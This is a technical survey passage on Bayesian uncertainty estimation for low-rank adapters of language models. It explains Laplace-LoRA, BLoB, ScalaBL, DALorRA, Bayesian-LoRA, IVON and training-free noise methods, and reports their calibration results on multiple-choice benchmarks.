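For each training question xₙ, one takes the gradient of the log probability of every possible answer, multiplies each gradient by its own transpose to form a matrix, and averages these matrices using the model's own probabilities for the answers. Since this is a sum of squares, its curvature is never negative. The covariance of the posterior becomes

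Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

In the original paper, the formula for Σ has the wrong sign in front of λ, and the formula for F is missing a logarithm. Samplawski and colleagues give the correct formula for Σ, and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the correct one for F.

For a question with two options, the contribution to F is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the logit, where p is the probability of one option. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% confident, so training questions that the model already answers with near-certainty add almost nothing to the curvature. The number of questions also limits the curvature. With the 640 questions of Winogrande-small, the exact Fisher matrix has curvature in at most 640 independent directions, out of about 6 million in the weight space. In the other directions, only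 the prior limits the weights, and the variance is 1/λ.

### Storing the Fisher matrix

The full Fisher matrix for these adapters would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues shrink it with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which ignores interactions between layers and keeps one block per layer. They treat the adapter's matrices A and B as separate layers, so the posterior also ignores that a change in one could compensate for a change in the other.

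Within a layer, the gradient for the weight matrix is the product of the layer's input a and the gradient g at its output. KFAC assumes that the sizes and directions of a and g are unrelated, so that one can average them separately:

F_layer ≈ N × mean(aaᵀ) ⊗ mean(ggᵀ)

N is the number of training examples, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another.

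In LLaMA-2-7B, a rank-8 matrix A in an attention layer has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights, so its exact block of F would have about a billion entries. The two Kronecker factors, an 8 by 8 matrix and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, have about 17 million entries in total. However, the larger factor is still as big as the frozen weight matrix, which low-rank adapters are meant to avoid training.

Yang and colleagues solve this by keeping only the ten strongest directions of the large factor, which takes 4,096 × 10 = 40,960 numbers. To avoid building the full factor, they append each new vector a or g to the current ten columns, compute a singular value decomposition (which finds the directions that account for most of the variation), and keep the top ten again. Dropping the weaker directions makes F smaller, so the posterior is wider than it would be with the full factor.

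The method adds little to the memory and time used in training. On the six datasets, peak memory rose by 1% to 5%, for example from 8.34 to 8.43 gigabytes on Winogrande-small. Running time rose by 2% to 14%, but this included computing the curvature ten times during each run. The method needs to compute it only once, which Yang and colleagues estimate would add about 1%.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain logits

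One could now draw adapters from the Gaussian and run the model with each. Yang and colleagues instead replace the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, which earlier work on image models had found to predict better:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(θ − θ̂)

Here f(x, θ) is the list of logits for a question x, and J is the Jacobian, which holds the gradient of each logit with respect to each adapter weight. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the logits follow the distribution

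N(f(x, θ̂), JΣJᵀ)

A logit has a large variance if it depends strongly on weights that the training data left undetermined. For example, suppose an adapter has two weights, u and v, with λ = 1, and the training data give u a curvature of 15 and v a curvature of 0. The posterior variance is then 1/(15 + 1) = 1/16 for u and 1/(0 + 1) = 1 for v.

Suppose the model answers two test questions with two options each. On both, option A has a logit of 4 and option B's logit is fixed at 0, so the ordinary model has a confidence of 0.98 in A. The logit of A depends only on u in the first question and only on v in the second, with a gradient of 4 in each case. Its variance is therefore 4² × 1/16 = 1 in the first question and 4² × 1 = 16 in the second.

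The Bayesian model average has no exact formula here, but the probit approximation comes close. It divides the mean logit m by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the logit's variance, before applying the softmax. Two questions with a mean logit of 4 get the same confidence from the ordinary model, whatever their variances. With a variance of 1, the approximation lowers the logit to 3.39 and the confidence to 0.97. With a variance of 16, it lowers them to 1.48 and 0.81 (numerical integration gives a confidence of 0.82).

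This is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each question, 1.18 for one and 2.70 for the other. This is also why the method improves calibration without improving accuracy. On a two-option question, averaging over a Gaussian moves the confidence towards one half but never past it, so the preferred option stays the same.

With more than two options, the covariances between logits matter too. If two logits always rise and fall together, the softmax probabilities of those options keep the same ratio, but a formula that uses only their separate variances can still change that ratio. Yang and colleagues compared several approximations and got the best results overall by sampling from the full Gaussian. They factor JΣJᵀ into LLᵀ. For each sample, they draw a vector ξ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and apply the softmax to the logits f(x, θ̂) + Lξ. They then average the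 probabilities across samples.

Drawing extra samples adds little computation because it needs no further passes through the network. Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian, and Samplawski and colleagues found the method's memory use at prediction time a serious drawback on larger models.

### Choosing λ from the training data

The posterior variance in most directions is close to 1/λ, so the choice of λ largely decides how much the method lowers the model's confidence. Yang and colleagues' default is to choose the λ with the highest marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. This is the probability of the training answers averaged over all adapters that the prior allows, the same quantity as p(D) in Bayes' rule. The Laplace approximation gives it a closed form:

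log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | θ̂) − ½ [λ‖θ̂‖² + log det(F + λI) − P log λ]

P is the number of adapter weights and ‖θ̂‖² is the sum of their squares. The first term does not depend on λ. The term λ‖θ̂‖² penalises a large λ, because a narrow prior makes the trained weights improbable. The last two terms together penalise a small λ, because a broad prior spreads its probability over many adapters that fit the data badly.

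Setting the derivative to zero shows where the balance lies, a result that goes back to MacKay:

λ = γ / ‖θ̂‖², where γ = Σᵢ fᵢ / (fᵢ + λ)

Here fᵢ is the curvature of F in direction i. Each term of γ is close to 1 if the data determine that direction much better than the prior does, and close to 0 if the prior determines it much better. So γ is the effective number of directions that the data determine.

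All of this uses only the training set, which is useful with a few hundred labelled examples, where holding some back for validation makes the trained model worse. Yang and colleagues computed F once and then took 100 gradient steps on λ. If a validation set is available, one can instead choose the λ that minimises NLL on it.

### Results on LLaMA-2-7B

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on six datasets: two sizes of Winogrande; the Challenge and Easy sets of ARC, which come from school science exams; OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science; and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives their results after 5,000 training steps, with λ chosen by marginal likelihood. The last-layer version takes less computation because it puts a posterior only on the output layer's adapter.

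| Dataset | Training questions (approx.) | ECE, ordinary adapter | ECE, last-layer Laplace | ECE, full Laplace | NLL, ordinary adapter | NLL, last-layer Laplace | NLL, full Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,120 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
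| Winogrande-medium | 2,560 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On Winogrande-small, the full method cut ECE from 31.2 to 2.1 points and NLL from 3.15 to 0.60. Accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 67.3%, and it changed by no more than one point on any dataset. The older methods reduced ECE far less on Winogrande-small, to 29.4 points with Monte Carlo dropout and 24.7 with an ensemble of three adapters.

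BoolQ is the exception, because the ordinary adapter was hardly overconfident there. Its training set is large enough that 5,000 steps of four questions each make only about two passes over it. Averaging the last three saved checkpoints gave an ECE of 1.2 points on BoolQ, slightly better than Laplace-LoRA.

An NLL of 0.60 is much better than 3.15 but still modest. A model with 67.4% accuracy that gave its chosen option a probability of 0.674 on every question would have an NLL of 0.63. Most of the gain on Winogrande-small therefore came from lowering confidence on all questions, which temperature scaling can also do, and only a little came from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

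To compare Laplace-LoRA fairly with temperature scaling, Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of each training set and used it to pick the most accurate checkpoint and to tune the temperature and λ. Laplace-LoRA had the lower ECE on five of the six datasets, for example 7.8 points against 12.8 on Winogrande-small and 3.5 against 7.2 on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had the lower ECE, 4.6 points against 7.5. Laplace-LoRA had the lower NLL on all six, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. On Winogrande-small, the NLL was 2.75 for the ordinary adapter, 0.68 for temperature scaling and 0.66 for Laplace-LoRA.

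So a single number tuned on held-out data recovered nearly all of the improvement in NLL. The stronger argument for Laplace-LoRA in these experiments is that it does not require held-out data. Its best ECE on Winogrande-small, 2.1 points, came from training on all 640 questions and setting λ by marginal likelihood, although the two experiments also used different checkpoints.

### Unfamiliar questions

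Temperature scaling should work least well under distribution shift. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving the model trained on OpenBookQA fairly similar questions from ARC and less similar ones from four subject areas of MMLU.

With λ set by marginal likelihood, Laplace-LoRA did better than the ordinary adapter in every test. ECE fell from 22.2 to 8.8 points on ARC-Challenge, from 15.8 to 6.2 on ARC-Easy, from 34.2 to 17.9 on the MMLU health questions, and from 35.2 to 24.7 on the law questions.

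These last figures are still poor. The model got 49.1% of the health questions right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 67%. Its NLL on them fell from 2.09 to 1.50, but giving each of the four options equal probability would have scored 1.39. The model also did worse than equal probabilities in law and engineering. It did better only in computer science, where its NLL was 1.35.

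Laplace-LoRA is compared with temperature scaling only in the experiment with a validation set. It was clearly better calibrated on the two ARC sets, with an ECE of 5.5 points against 9.4 on ARC-Challenge and 3.1 against 6.3 on ARC-Easy. On MMLU, the expected advantage of a posterior mostly did not appear. The two methods were level on health, at 17.6 points for Laplace-LoRA and 17.4 for temperature scaling, while Laplace-LoRA was a little worse in law and better in computer science and engineering. The last-layer version of Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE of all methods in each of the four MMLU areas.

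### Which layers and which curvature

The last-layer version did well there because its λ was tuned on a validation set. With λ set by marginal likelihood, this version made almost no difference on Winogrande-medium, OpenBookQA or BoolQ, as the table shows. To find out why, Yang and colleagues measured which layers the variance of the logits came from. In the full method, nearly all of it came from the layers below the output layer, so a posterior over the output layer alone had too little variance to lower the model's confidence.

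Tuning λ on validation data hides this shortcoming, because λ can fall until the last layer produces the variance that best fits the validation questions. λ then acts more like a temperature than a prior belief about weights, and Yang and colleagues accept that the result is very different from the posterior that Bayesian inference would give.

A posterior over half of the layers was often enough. With 16 layers, ECE was higher than with all layers on Winogrande-small (2.8 points compared with 2.1), but lower on the other five datasets. This fits Nalisnick's report at Dagstuhl about partly random networks.

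Yang and colleagues also tried the simplest form of curvature, the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which treats all weights as independent. With λ set by marginal likelihood, this gave a higher ECE than the ordinary adapter on three datasets. On BoolQ, ECE rose from 4.0 to 17.0 points, and on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2%. They conclude that the correlations between weights that KFAC captures are important.

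Their further results weaken that conclusion. When they tuned λ on validation data, the diagonal version's NLL was within 0.01 of KFAC's on every dataset. Most of the diagonal version's worse performance seems to have come from a bad choice of λ, which harms it more than KFAC.

### When the marginal likelihood picks the wrong λ

The full method with KFAC sometimes failed in a similar way. When Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments on Mistral-7B, a stronger model of the same size, the method lowered ECE from 22.0 to 8.2 points on Winogrande-small but raised it from 16.1 to 21.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5 to 21.6 on ARC-Easy.

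Laplace-LoRA must have made the model underconfident, because overconfidence alone cannot explain these calibration errors. The model got 89.4% of the ARC-Easy questions right, so if it had been overconfident throughout, its average confidence would have been 111%. NLL still improved on both datasets, from 0.75 to 0.48 on ARC-Easy, because it penalizes a right answer given with low confidence much less than a wrong answer given with high confidence.

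Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, had the same problem when they reimplemented Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B to compare it with their own method, which learns the posterior during training. On ARC-Easy, applying the Laplace approximation lowered the original adapter's accuracy from 86.6% to 80.1% and raised its ECE from 12.1 to 33.3 points, which is again too high for overconfidence alone to explain. Yang and colleagues had reported an ECE of 5.4 points on the same dataset with the same base model.

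On ARC-Challenge, Laplace-LoRA failed to train under the settings that Wang and colleagues used for everything else, so they gave it a dropout rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, stopped at 5,000 of 10,000 steps, and got an ECE of 16.3 points. Yang and colleagues had used these settings on all six datasets, though Wang and colleagues call the change an unfair advantage for Laplace-LoRA. The re-run is therefore better evidence that the method is sensitive to how the adapter was trained than that the original results were wrong. Its other results largely agreed with the original ones. ECE on Winogrande-small fell from 29.8 to 4.2 points, and under shift from OpenBookQA to ARC-Challenge and to college physics, Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated than Wang and colleagues' own method.

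The most direct test of the marginal likelihood is in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* by Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model from 2019, and varied only how they chose λ. In AG News, one of their datasets, the model sorts news articles into four topics. With 1,024 labelled articles, the ordinary adapter had 90.2% accuracy and an ECE of 8.4 points. Setting λ by marginal likelihood reduced accuracy to 84.2% and raised ECE to 47.4 points. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 37%, not far above the 25% of a random guess.

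With only 64 articles, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 39.8%. On two datasets of film and product reviews, again with 1,024 examples, ECE rose from 8.5 to 29.3 points on one and from 6.0 to 30.3 on the other, though NLL improved on both.

A likely cause is that the formula for the marginal likelihood treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior, even though λ played no part in training in these experiments. MacKay's formula, λ = γ/‖θ̂‖², suggests two ways this could make λ too low and the posterior too wide. First, fine-tuning starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Without weight decay to shrink them, the random numbers in A can inflate ‖θ̂‖² without reflecting anything in the data. Second, long training makes the model nearly certain of its training answers, which reduces the curvature and therefore γ.

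Kuśmierczyk and colleagues propose estimating λ before fine-tuning, from the pretrained model's errors. They assume that a single adapter generated all the training labels. If that adapter is large, two examples whose outputs respond in the same way to changes in the weights should tend to have errors in the same direction. The strength of this pattern across all pairs of examples gives an estimate of how large the adapter should be, and hence of λ.

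The calculation took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. On AG News with 1,024 articles, the method gave an ECE of 3.4 points, close to the 3.0 obtained by choosing λ on validation data, and accuracy stayed at 90.2%. The method had a lower NLL than the ordinary adapter in all 46 runs across four datasets.

The estimate works less well for adapters of higher rank. The estimated λ falls in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the rank, but the best λ in the paper's experiments fell almost in proportion to 1/r. At rank 64 on AG News, the estimated λ of 835 gave an NLL of 0.49, while the best λ of 158 gave 0.30. The paper attributes the gap to the linear approximation of the network. Under the prior, the adapter is a product of two random matrices, so its variance depends on 1/λ². The linear approximation keeps only the effect of changing A or B separately, and the variance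 of its predictions depends on 1/λ. Adding a temperature tuned on validation data removed the increase in NLL, but this requires held-out data again.

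## Variational and other posteriors for low-rank adapters

Laplace-LoRA can only add a spread around weights that ordinary training has already chosen, even when those weights are badly overfitted. Variational inference instead learns the distribution's centre and spread together during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues brought this approach to language model adapters in 2024 with BLoB, which is now the usual reference point. Most later designs differ from BLoB in which part of the adapter they make random.

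### The variational objective

Variational inference approximates the posterior p(θ | D) with the closest member of a family of simple distributions q(θ), such as Gaussians with an adjustable mean and standard deviation for each weight. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

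Nobody can compute this divergence directly, because the posterior contains the unknown p(D). But Bayes' rule says that log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D). Putting this into the divergence and rearranging gives

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D))

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The left-hand side does not depend on q. Any change to q that raises the first two terms together must therefore lower the last one, which is the distance to the posterior. The first two terms form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It is a lower bound on log p(D), the evidence, because the last term is never negative. Computing it requires only the likelihood and the prior.

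The two parts of the ELBO pull in opposite directions. The expected log-likelihood alone would shrink q to a point at the best-fitting weights, while the KL term alone would make q equal to the prior. Take a single weight whose loss has curvature c and whose prior variance is 1/λ. Noise with standard deviation σ raises the average loss by ½cσ², and the KL term contributes −log σ + ½λσ². The total is lowest at

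σ² = 1/(c + λ)

which is the Laplace approximation again. The two methods differ when the loss is not a parabola. Variational training minimises the loss averaged over the noise, so it also moves the mean away from narrow minima, where small disturbances do a lot of damage, and towards broader ones.

Training needs the gradient of that average with respect to σ, although the weights themselves are random. The standard solution is to write each sample as

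θ = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

All the randomness is now in ε, so backpropagation can treat μ and σ as ordinary parameters. If g is the gradient of the loss at the sampled weight, the gradient for μ is g and the gradient for σ is gε. When the loss rises whichever way the noise pushes the weight, g and ε have the same sign, so gε is positive and the optimiser shrinks σ. One sample of ε per step gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Charles Blundell and colleagues introduced this training method in 2015 as Bayes by Backprop.

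It works poorly when applied to adapters without changes. When Wang and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy on Winogrande-small fell to 56.5%, with a standard deviation of almost eight points across runs.

### How BLoB works

BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation) gives every entry of A its own Gaussian. The matrix M holds the means and the matrix Ω the standard deviations. Each entry of B remains a single trained value.

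This asymmetry arises because B starts at zero in LoRA, so noise in A initially leaves the pretrained model's outputs unchanged. Noise in B would multiply the random starting values of A and disturb every output. The disturbance averages to zero over many samples, but each training step uses only one sample. When Wang and colleagues gave both matrices the same initial spread, the loss became undefined on all six datasets. Training succeeded after they greatly reduced the spread of B, but NLL on Winogrande-small was 0.80, compared with 0.63 when only A was random. Making both matrices random also doubled the number of extra parameters.

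Leaving B without a distribution can be justified by treating it as a fixed setting of the model. The ELBO is then a lower bound on the model's log evidence, log p(D | B), and training picks the B that maximises this bound. Laplace-LoRA chooses λ in a similar way, but λ is one number, whereas B has 32,768 entries in a 4,096-wide layer at rank 8, which is enough to overfit a small dataset.

A distribution over A implies one over the full weight matrix W = W₀ + BA. Its mean is W₀ + BM, and the covariance of its column j is

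B diag(Ω₁ⱼ², …, Ωᵣⱼ²) Bᵀ

The columns of W vary independently, but the entries within a column vary together. Suppose the rank is 1, B is the column (1, 2), and an entry of A has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two weights in the corresponding column of W then have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 and are perfectly correlated. At rank 8, each column of 4,096 weights can vary in only eight directions, which B determines.

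The prior on A is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σₚ = 0.2. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence over A equals the divergence over the full matrix W, provided the prior on W is centred on the pretrained weights and varies in the same eight directions. This avoids any calculation in the larger space, but it means the prior on W changes as training changes B.

Two further techniques make training fast enough. First, BLoB keeps the standard deviations positive by setting Ω = G², where Bayes by Backprop uses the softplus function, Ω = log(1 + exp(ρ)). Standard deviations start near 0.002 and may have to grow a hundredfold. When Ω is small, a gradient step of size η on the KL term increases Ω by about ηΩ with softplus, but by 4η with the square, however small Ω is. In a simulation with only the KL term, a standard deviation starting at 0.01 took nearly 100,000 steps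 to reach a prior value of 1 with softplus and about 5,000 with the square.

The second technique, flipout, reduces the noise in the gradients. If all the examples in a batch share one random draw of A, the errors in their gradients are correlated. Drawing A separately for each example would take a lot of computation. Flipout instead draws A once and, for each example, flips the signs of a different random set of rows and columns in the noise added to A's mean. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so every flipped version is as probable as the original.

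BLoB draws N = 10 samples of A for its Bayesian model average. With N = 0, it uses the mean M without sampling.

### BLoB on LLaMA-2-7B

Wang and colleagues used the same six datasets as Yang and colleagues and trained for 5,000 steps.

| Dataset | Accuracy, N = 0 | Accuracy, N = 10 | ECE, plain LoRA | ECE, N = 0 | ECE, N = 10 | NLL, plain LoRA | NLL, N = 0 | NLL, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
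| Winogrande-small | 70.9 | 69.1 | 29.8 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 3.17 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.8 | 68.8 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 2.85 | 1.19 | 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.7 | 85.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Winogrande-medium | 74.6 | 73.7 | 20.6 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 82.7 | 81.5 | 12.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | 86.8 | 87.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

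On Winogrande-small, ECE fell from 29.83 points with plain LoRA to 9.35 with ten samples from BLoB. Accuracy with ten samples was within one point of plain LoRA on every dataset. Compared with using BLoB's mean, sampling lowered accuracy by about one to two points on five of the six datasets. Part of this loss comes from averaging too few samples. With five samples, accuracy on Winogrande-small was only 66.3%.

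Some of the benefit remains without averaging over posterior samples. In the N = 0 columns, the model is a point estimate with no epistemic uncertainty, but it still achieves 89% of the reduction in NLL on Winogrande-small and 45% of the reduction in ECE. Training with noise stops the model from becoming extremely confident, much as other forms of regularisation do. Averaging over samples provides the rest of the improvement in calibration.

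The comparison with 3.17 also makes an NLL of 0.63 look better than it is. A model with 69.1% accuracy that gave every chosen answer a probability of 0.691 would score 0.62. The 5,000-step run is also very long for 640 questions. When Wang and colleagues stopped after five passes over the data, plain LoRA's NLL was 0.82 and BLoB's was 0.65, a gap of 0.17 instead of 2.54.

The model trained on OpenBookQA was also tested on college chemistry and physics. BLoB lowered ECE from 21.7 to 9.8 points in chemistry and from 29.6 to 18.3 in physics. Its NLLs were 1.38 and 1.46, close to the 1.39 that results from giving every answer equal probability. BLoB made the model less overconfident, but the model's probabilities carried almost no information about which answer was right.

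BLoB lengthened training by 10% to 18% and used up to 13% more memory. It slowed prediction much more, taking 193 seconds to answer the Winogrande test questions with ten samples, compared with 17 seconds for plain LoRA. Laplace-LoRA took 311 seconds and needed three times as much memory, because of its Jacobians.

### Making less of the adapter random

In a 4,096-wide layer at rank 8, BLoB learns 32,768 extra standard deviations, one for each entry of A. ScalaBL, which Colin Samplawski and colleagues presented at the UAI conference in 2025, learns 8. It inserts a row of r scaling factors between the two matrices,

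ΔW = B diag(s₁, …, sᵣ) A

and gives only these factors a Gaussian distribution. A and B are trained as ordinary weights. The whole model needs about 1,000 extra parameters, and this let Samplawski and colleagues apply the method to a model with 32 billion weights.

This saving limits how the samples can differ. The adapter is a sum of r components, each of which pairs a pattern in the layer's input (a row of A) with a change to its output (a column of B). ScalaBL's samples vary the strength of each component but not its pattern. If an unfamiliar input matches none of the patterns, the adapter doesn't change the layer's output in any sample, so this layer adds no uncertainty. BLoB puts noise in every entry of A, so its samples give different outputs for any nonzero input.

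The same restriction applies to DALorRA, which replaces the scaling factors with on-off switches. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, give each of the r components a probability of being active and learn these probabilities by maximising an ELBO. Backpropagation cannot pass through a switch that is either 0 or 1, so during training they use a smooth approximation with values in between. At test time they draw ten sets of switches and average the predictions. This is close to Monte Carlo dropout on the components, except that the dropout rates are learned from the data. Learned rates worked better than switching off a fixed number of components at random, and the best fixed number varied between datasets.

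On Llama-3.1-8B, DALorRA, which learns a distribution over 520 switches, was about as well calibrated as BLoB, which learns one over 2.1 million weights. On Winogrande-small, DALorRA had an ECE of 7.8 points, compared with 8.8 for BLoB and 17.0 for plain LoRA. On the other five datasets, the two Bayesian methods were within about 1.5 points of each other.

Zhang and colleagues also report that DALorRA took 60% to 72% as long to train as plain LoRA, which they attribute to its sparsity. That explanation is doubtful because the adapter makes up less than 0.1% of the model, and the smooth switches used in training rarely remove a component completely, so there is little computation to skip. A difference in implementation seems more likely.

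C-LoRA, by Amir Hossein Rahmati and colleagues (2025), makes the uncertainty depend on the question. It puts a random matrix, 8 by 8 at rank 8, between B and A. A small neural network in each layer computes the matrix's means and variances from the current input. C-LoRA can therefore produce more noise for some questions than for others without relying on the geometry of the weights. It also departs from Bayes' rule, under which the posterior over weights depends on the training data and is the same for every test question. It is closer to the random attention weights of Fan and colleagues than to BLoB.

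In tests by Zhang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, C-LoRA took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long to train as plain LoRA. Its ECE on Winogrande-small was 16.8 points, barely lower than plain LoRA's, but on OpenBookQA it reduced ECE from 9.8 to 6.5.

### A and B both random

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, found a way to make both matrices random without the instability that Wang and colleagues met. They borrow a device from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Exact calculations with a Gaussian process become very expensive as the dataset grows, so sparse versions summarise it with a small set of "inducing" variables. Bayesian-LoRA gives each of A and B a small inducing matrix U, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, and generates the larger matrix from it:

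A = T₁ U T₂ + noise

T₁ and T₂ are learned matrices that expand U to the size of A, and B has its own U, T₁ and T₂. A normalising flow, which is a learned invertible transformation, allows the distribution of U to be non-Gaussian. The training objective is again an ELBO, with one KL term for the inducing matrices and another for the added noise.

Lin and colleagues observe that T₁UT₂ has the same form as LoRA's BA with a random core in the middle. They call this a structural isomorphism, but not a strict algebraic equivalence. An ordinary adapter is the special case in which the distribution of U shrinks to a point and the added noise vanishes, leaving BA fixed. A nearly noiseless version reproduced plain LoRA's results on OpenBookQA almost exactly, with an ECE of 9.77 points against 9.80.

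The method adds about 420,000 parameters to an adapter with 4.5 million. It takes 1.23 times as long to train as plain LoRA and, with four samples, 2.8 times as long to answer. Lin and colleagues ran it on larger models than most earlier work. On competition mathematics problems, it reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B from 12.2 to 5.8 points and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 9.0 to 6.3, with slightly higher accuracy on both. The Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs less computation per token than a dense model of the same size.

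The results on the usual six datasets are more mixed. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on two of them and the lowest NLL on four. On Winogrande-small, its ECE was 4.9 points, about half of BLoB's, but its NLL was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 obtained by giving both answers equal probability.

Some of the improvement may come from the training setup rather than Bayesian inference. Lin and colleagues used label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence by itself, and stopped each run at the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL. Their BLoB figures on these datasets are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, who did neither. Comparison with a plain adapter trained with the same label smoothing would show how much the random matrices contribute.

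The designs differ greatly in how many parameters they add. These figures are for rank-8 or similar adapters on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Method | What is random in each adapted layer | Extra parameters in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | All 32,768 entries of A | 2,129,920 |
| C-LoRA | An 8 by 8 matrix between B and A, with a distribution computed from the input | 578,240 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | A and B, generated from two 9 by 9 matrices | about 420,000 |
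| ScalaBL | 8 scaling factors | about 1,000 |
| DALorRA | 8 on-off switches | 520 |

The cost that users notice is the repeated forward pass at test time, which all five methods share.

### Posteriors from the optimiser

Some methods get a distribution over the weights from the training run with little extra computation. Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, continues training at a fairly high constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss. It records the weights at intervals and fits a Gaussian whose mean is their average. The covariance combines each weight's own variance with how the weights varied together in the last few records.

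In 2024, Emre Onal and colleagues applied this to adapters as SWAG-LoRA and found calibration competitive with more complicated Bayesian methods. Its weakness is that the spread of the weights depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the data. Doubling the learning rate makes the weights vary more, even though the dataset is no less informative.

IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), by Yuesong Shen and colleagues (2024), maximises an ELBO but costs about as much as Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses the second to scale its steps. IVON replaces the second with a running estimate h of the loss curvature and uses it twice. It scales the step, and it also sets the variance of the posterior,

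σ² = 1 / (N(h + δ))

where N is the number of training examples and δ is the strength of the weight decay, which plays the role of the prior. At each step IVON samples weights from this Gaussian, computes the gradient g there, and updates h with the product of g and the noise, divided by σ². If the gradient grows in the direction of the noise, the loss is curved and the variance shrinks. No separate standard deviations need training.

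In 2024, Bai Cong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA, replacing the usual optimiser with IVON. This improved accuracy by 2.8 points and ECE by 4.6. Bayesian adapters rarely improve accuracy, and IVON requires almost no change to existing training code. The user can set N in the formula to a value other than the true number of examples. A larger N gives a narrower posterior, as if there were more data.

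### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) applies to an adapter that has already been trained, and requires no further training. It keeps the trained weights as the posterior mean and searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's performance nearly unchanged (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*).

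TFB uses one noise level, σ, for all layers. Within each adapter, it scales the noise in A according to the size of B, because doubling B and halving A does not change the adapter's behaviour but would double the effect of a fixed amount of noise in A. TFB takes the singular value decomposition B = U diag(d) Vᵀ and rewrites the adapter as B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA, whose product is still BA. It then gives row i of A′ noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ. The factor dᵢ in B′ cancels the division, so the full weight matrix receives noise of size σ in each of the r directions that the adapter uses.

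A binary search then sets σ. Each round tries a value, measures the average NLL on 500 training questions, and raises σ if the NLL has changed by less than 0.3%, or lowers it otherwise. Five rounds are enough. The search needs no gradients, but on Winogrande-small it took 1,203 seconds, compared with 338 for training the adapter with the same batch size. On BoolQ, the largest dataset, the search took 1,452 seconds, compared with 6,489 for training.

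For ordinary adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement was modest on questions from the training distribution. ECE fell from 16.4 to 11.6 points on ARC-Challenge and from 9.8 to 7.2 on OpenBookQA. The improvement was larger under distribution shift. When the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA answered ARC-Challenge questions, ECE fell from 14.5 to 6.5, and on college chemistry questions it fell from 32.5 to 14.6.

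TFB did best when Shi and colleagues applied it to the mean of a BLoB adapter, discarding BLoB's learned standard deviations. Its ECE was then 2.7 points on OpenBookQA, compared with 2.9 for BLoB, and 3.8 on Winogrande-medium, compared with 4.3. BLoB was better on ARC-Challenge, with 5.4 to TFB's 6.5. One number for the whole model replaced 2.1 million separate standard deviations with little loss. Most of BLoB's advantage over ordinary adapters in these tests seems to come from where its noisy training puts the mean, and from having a suitable amount of noise overall.

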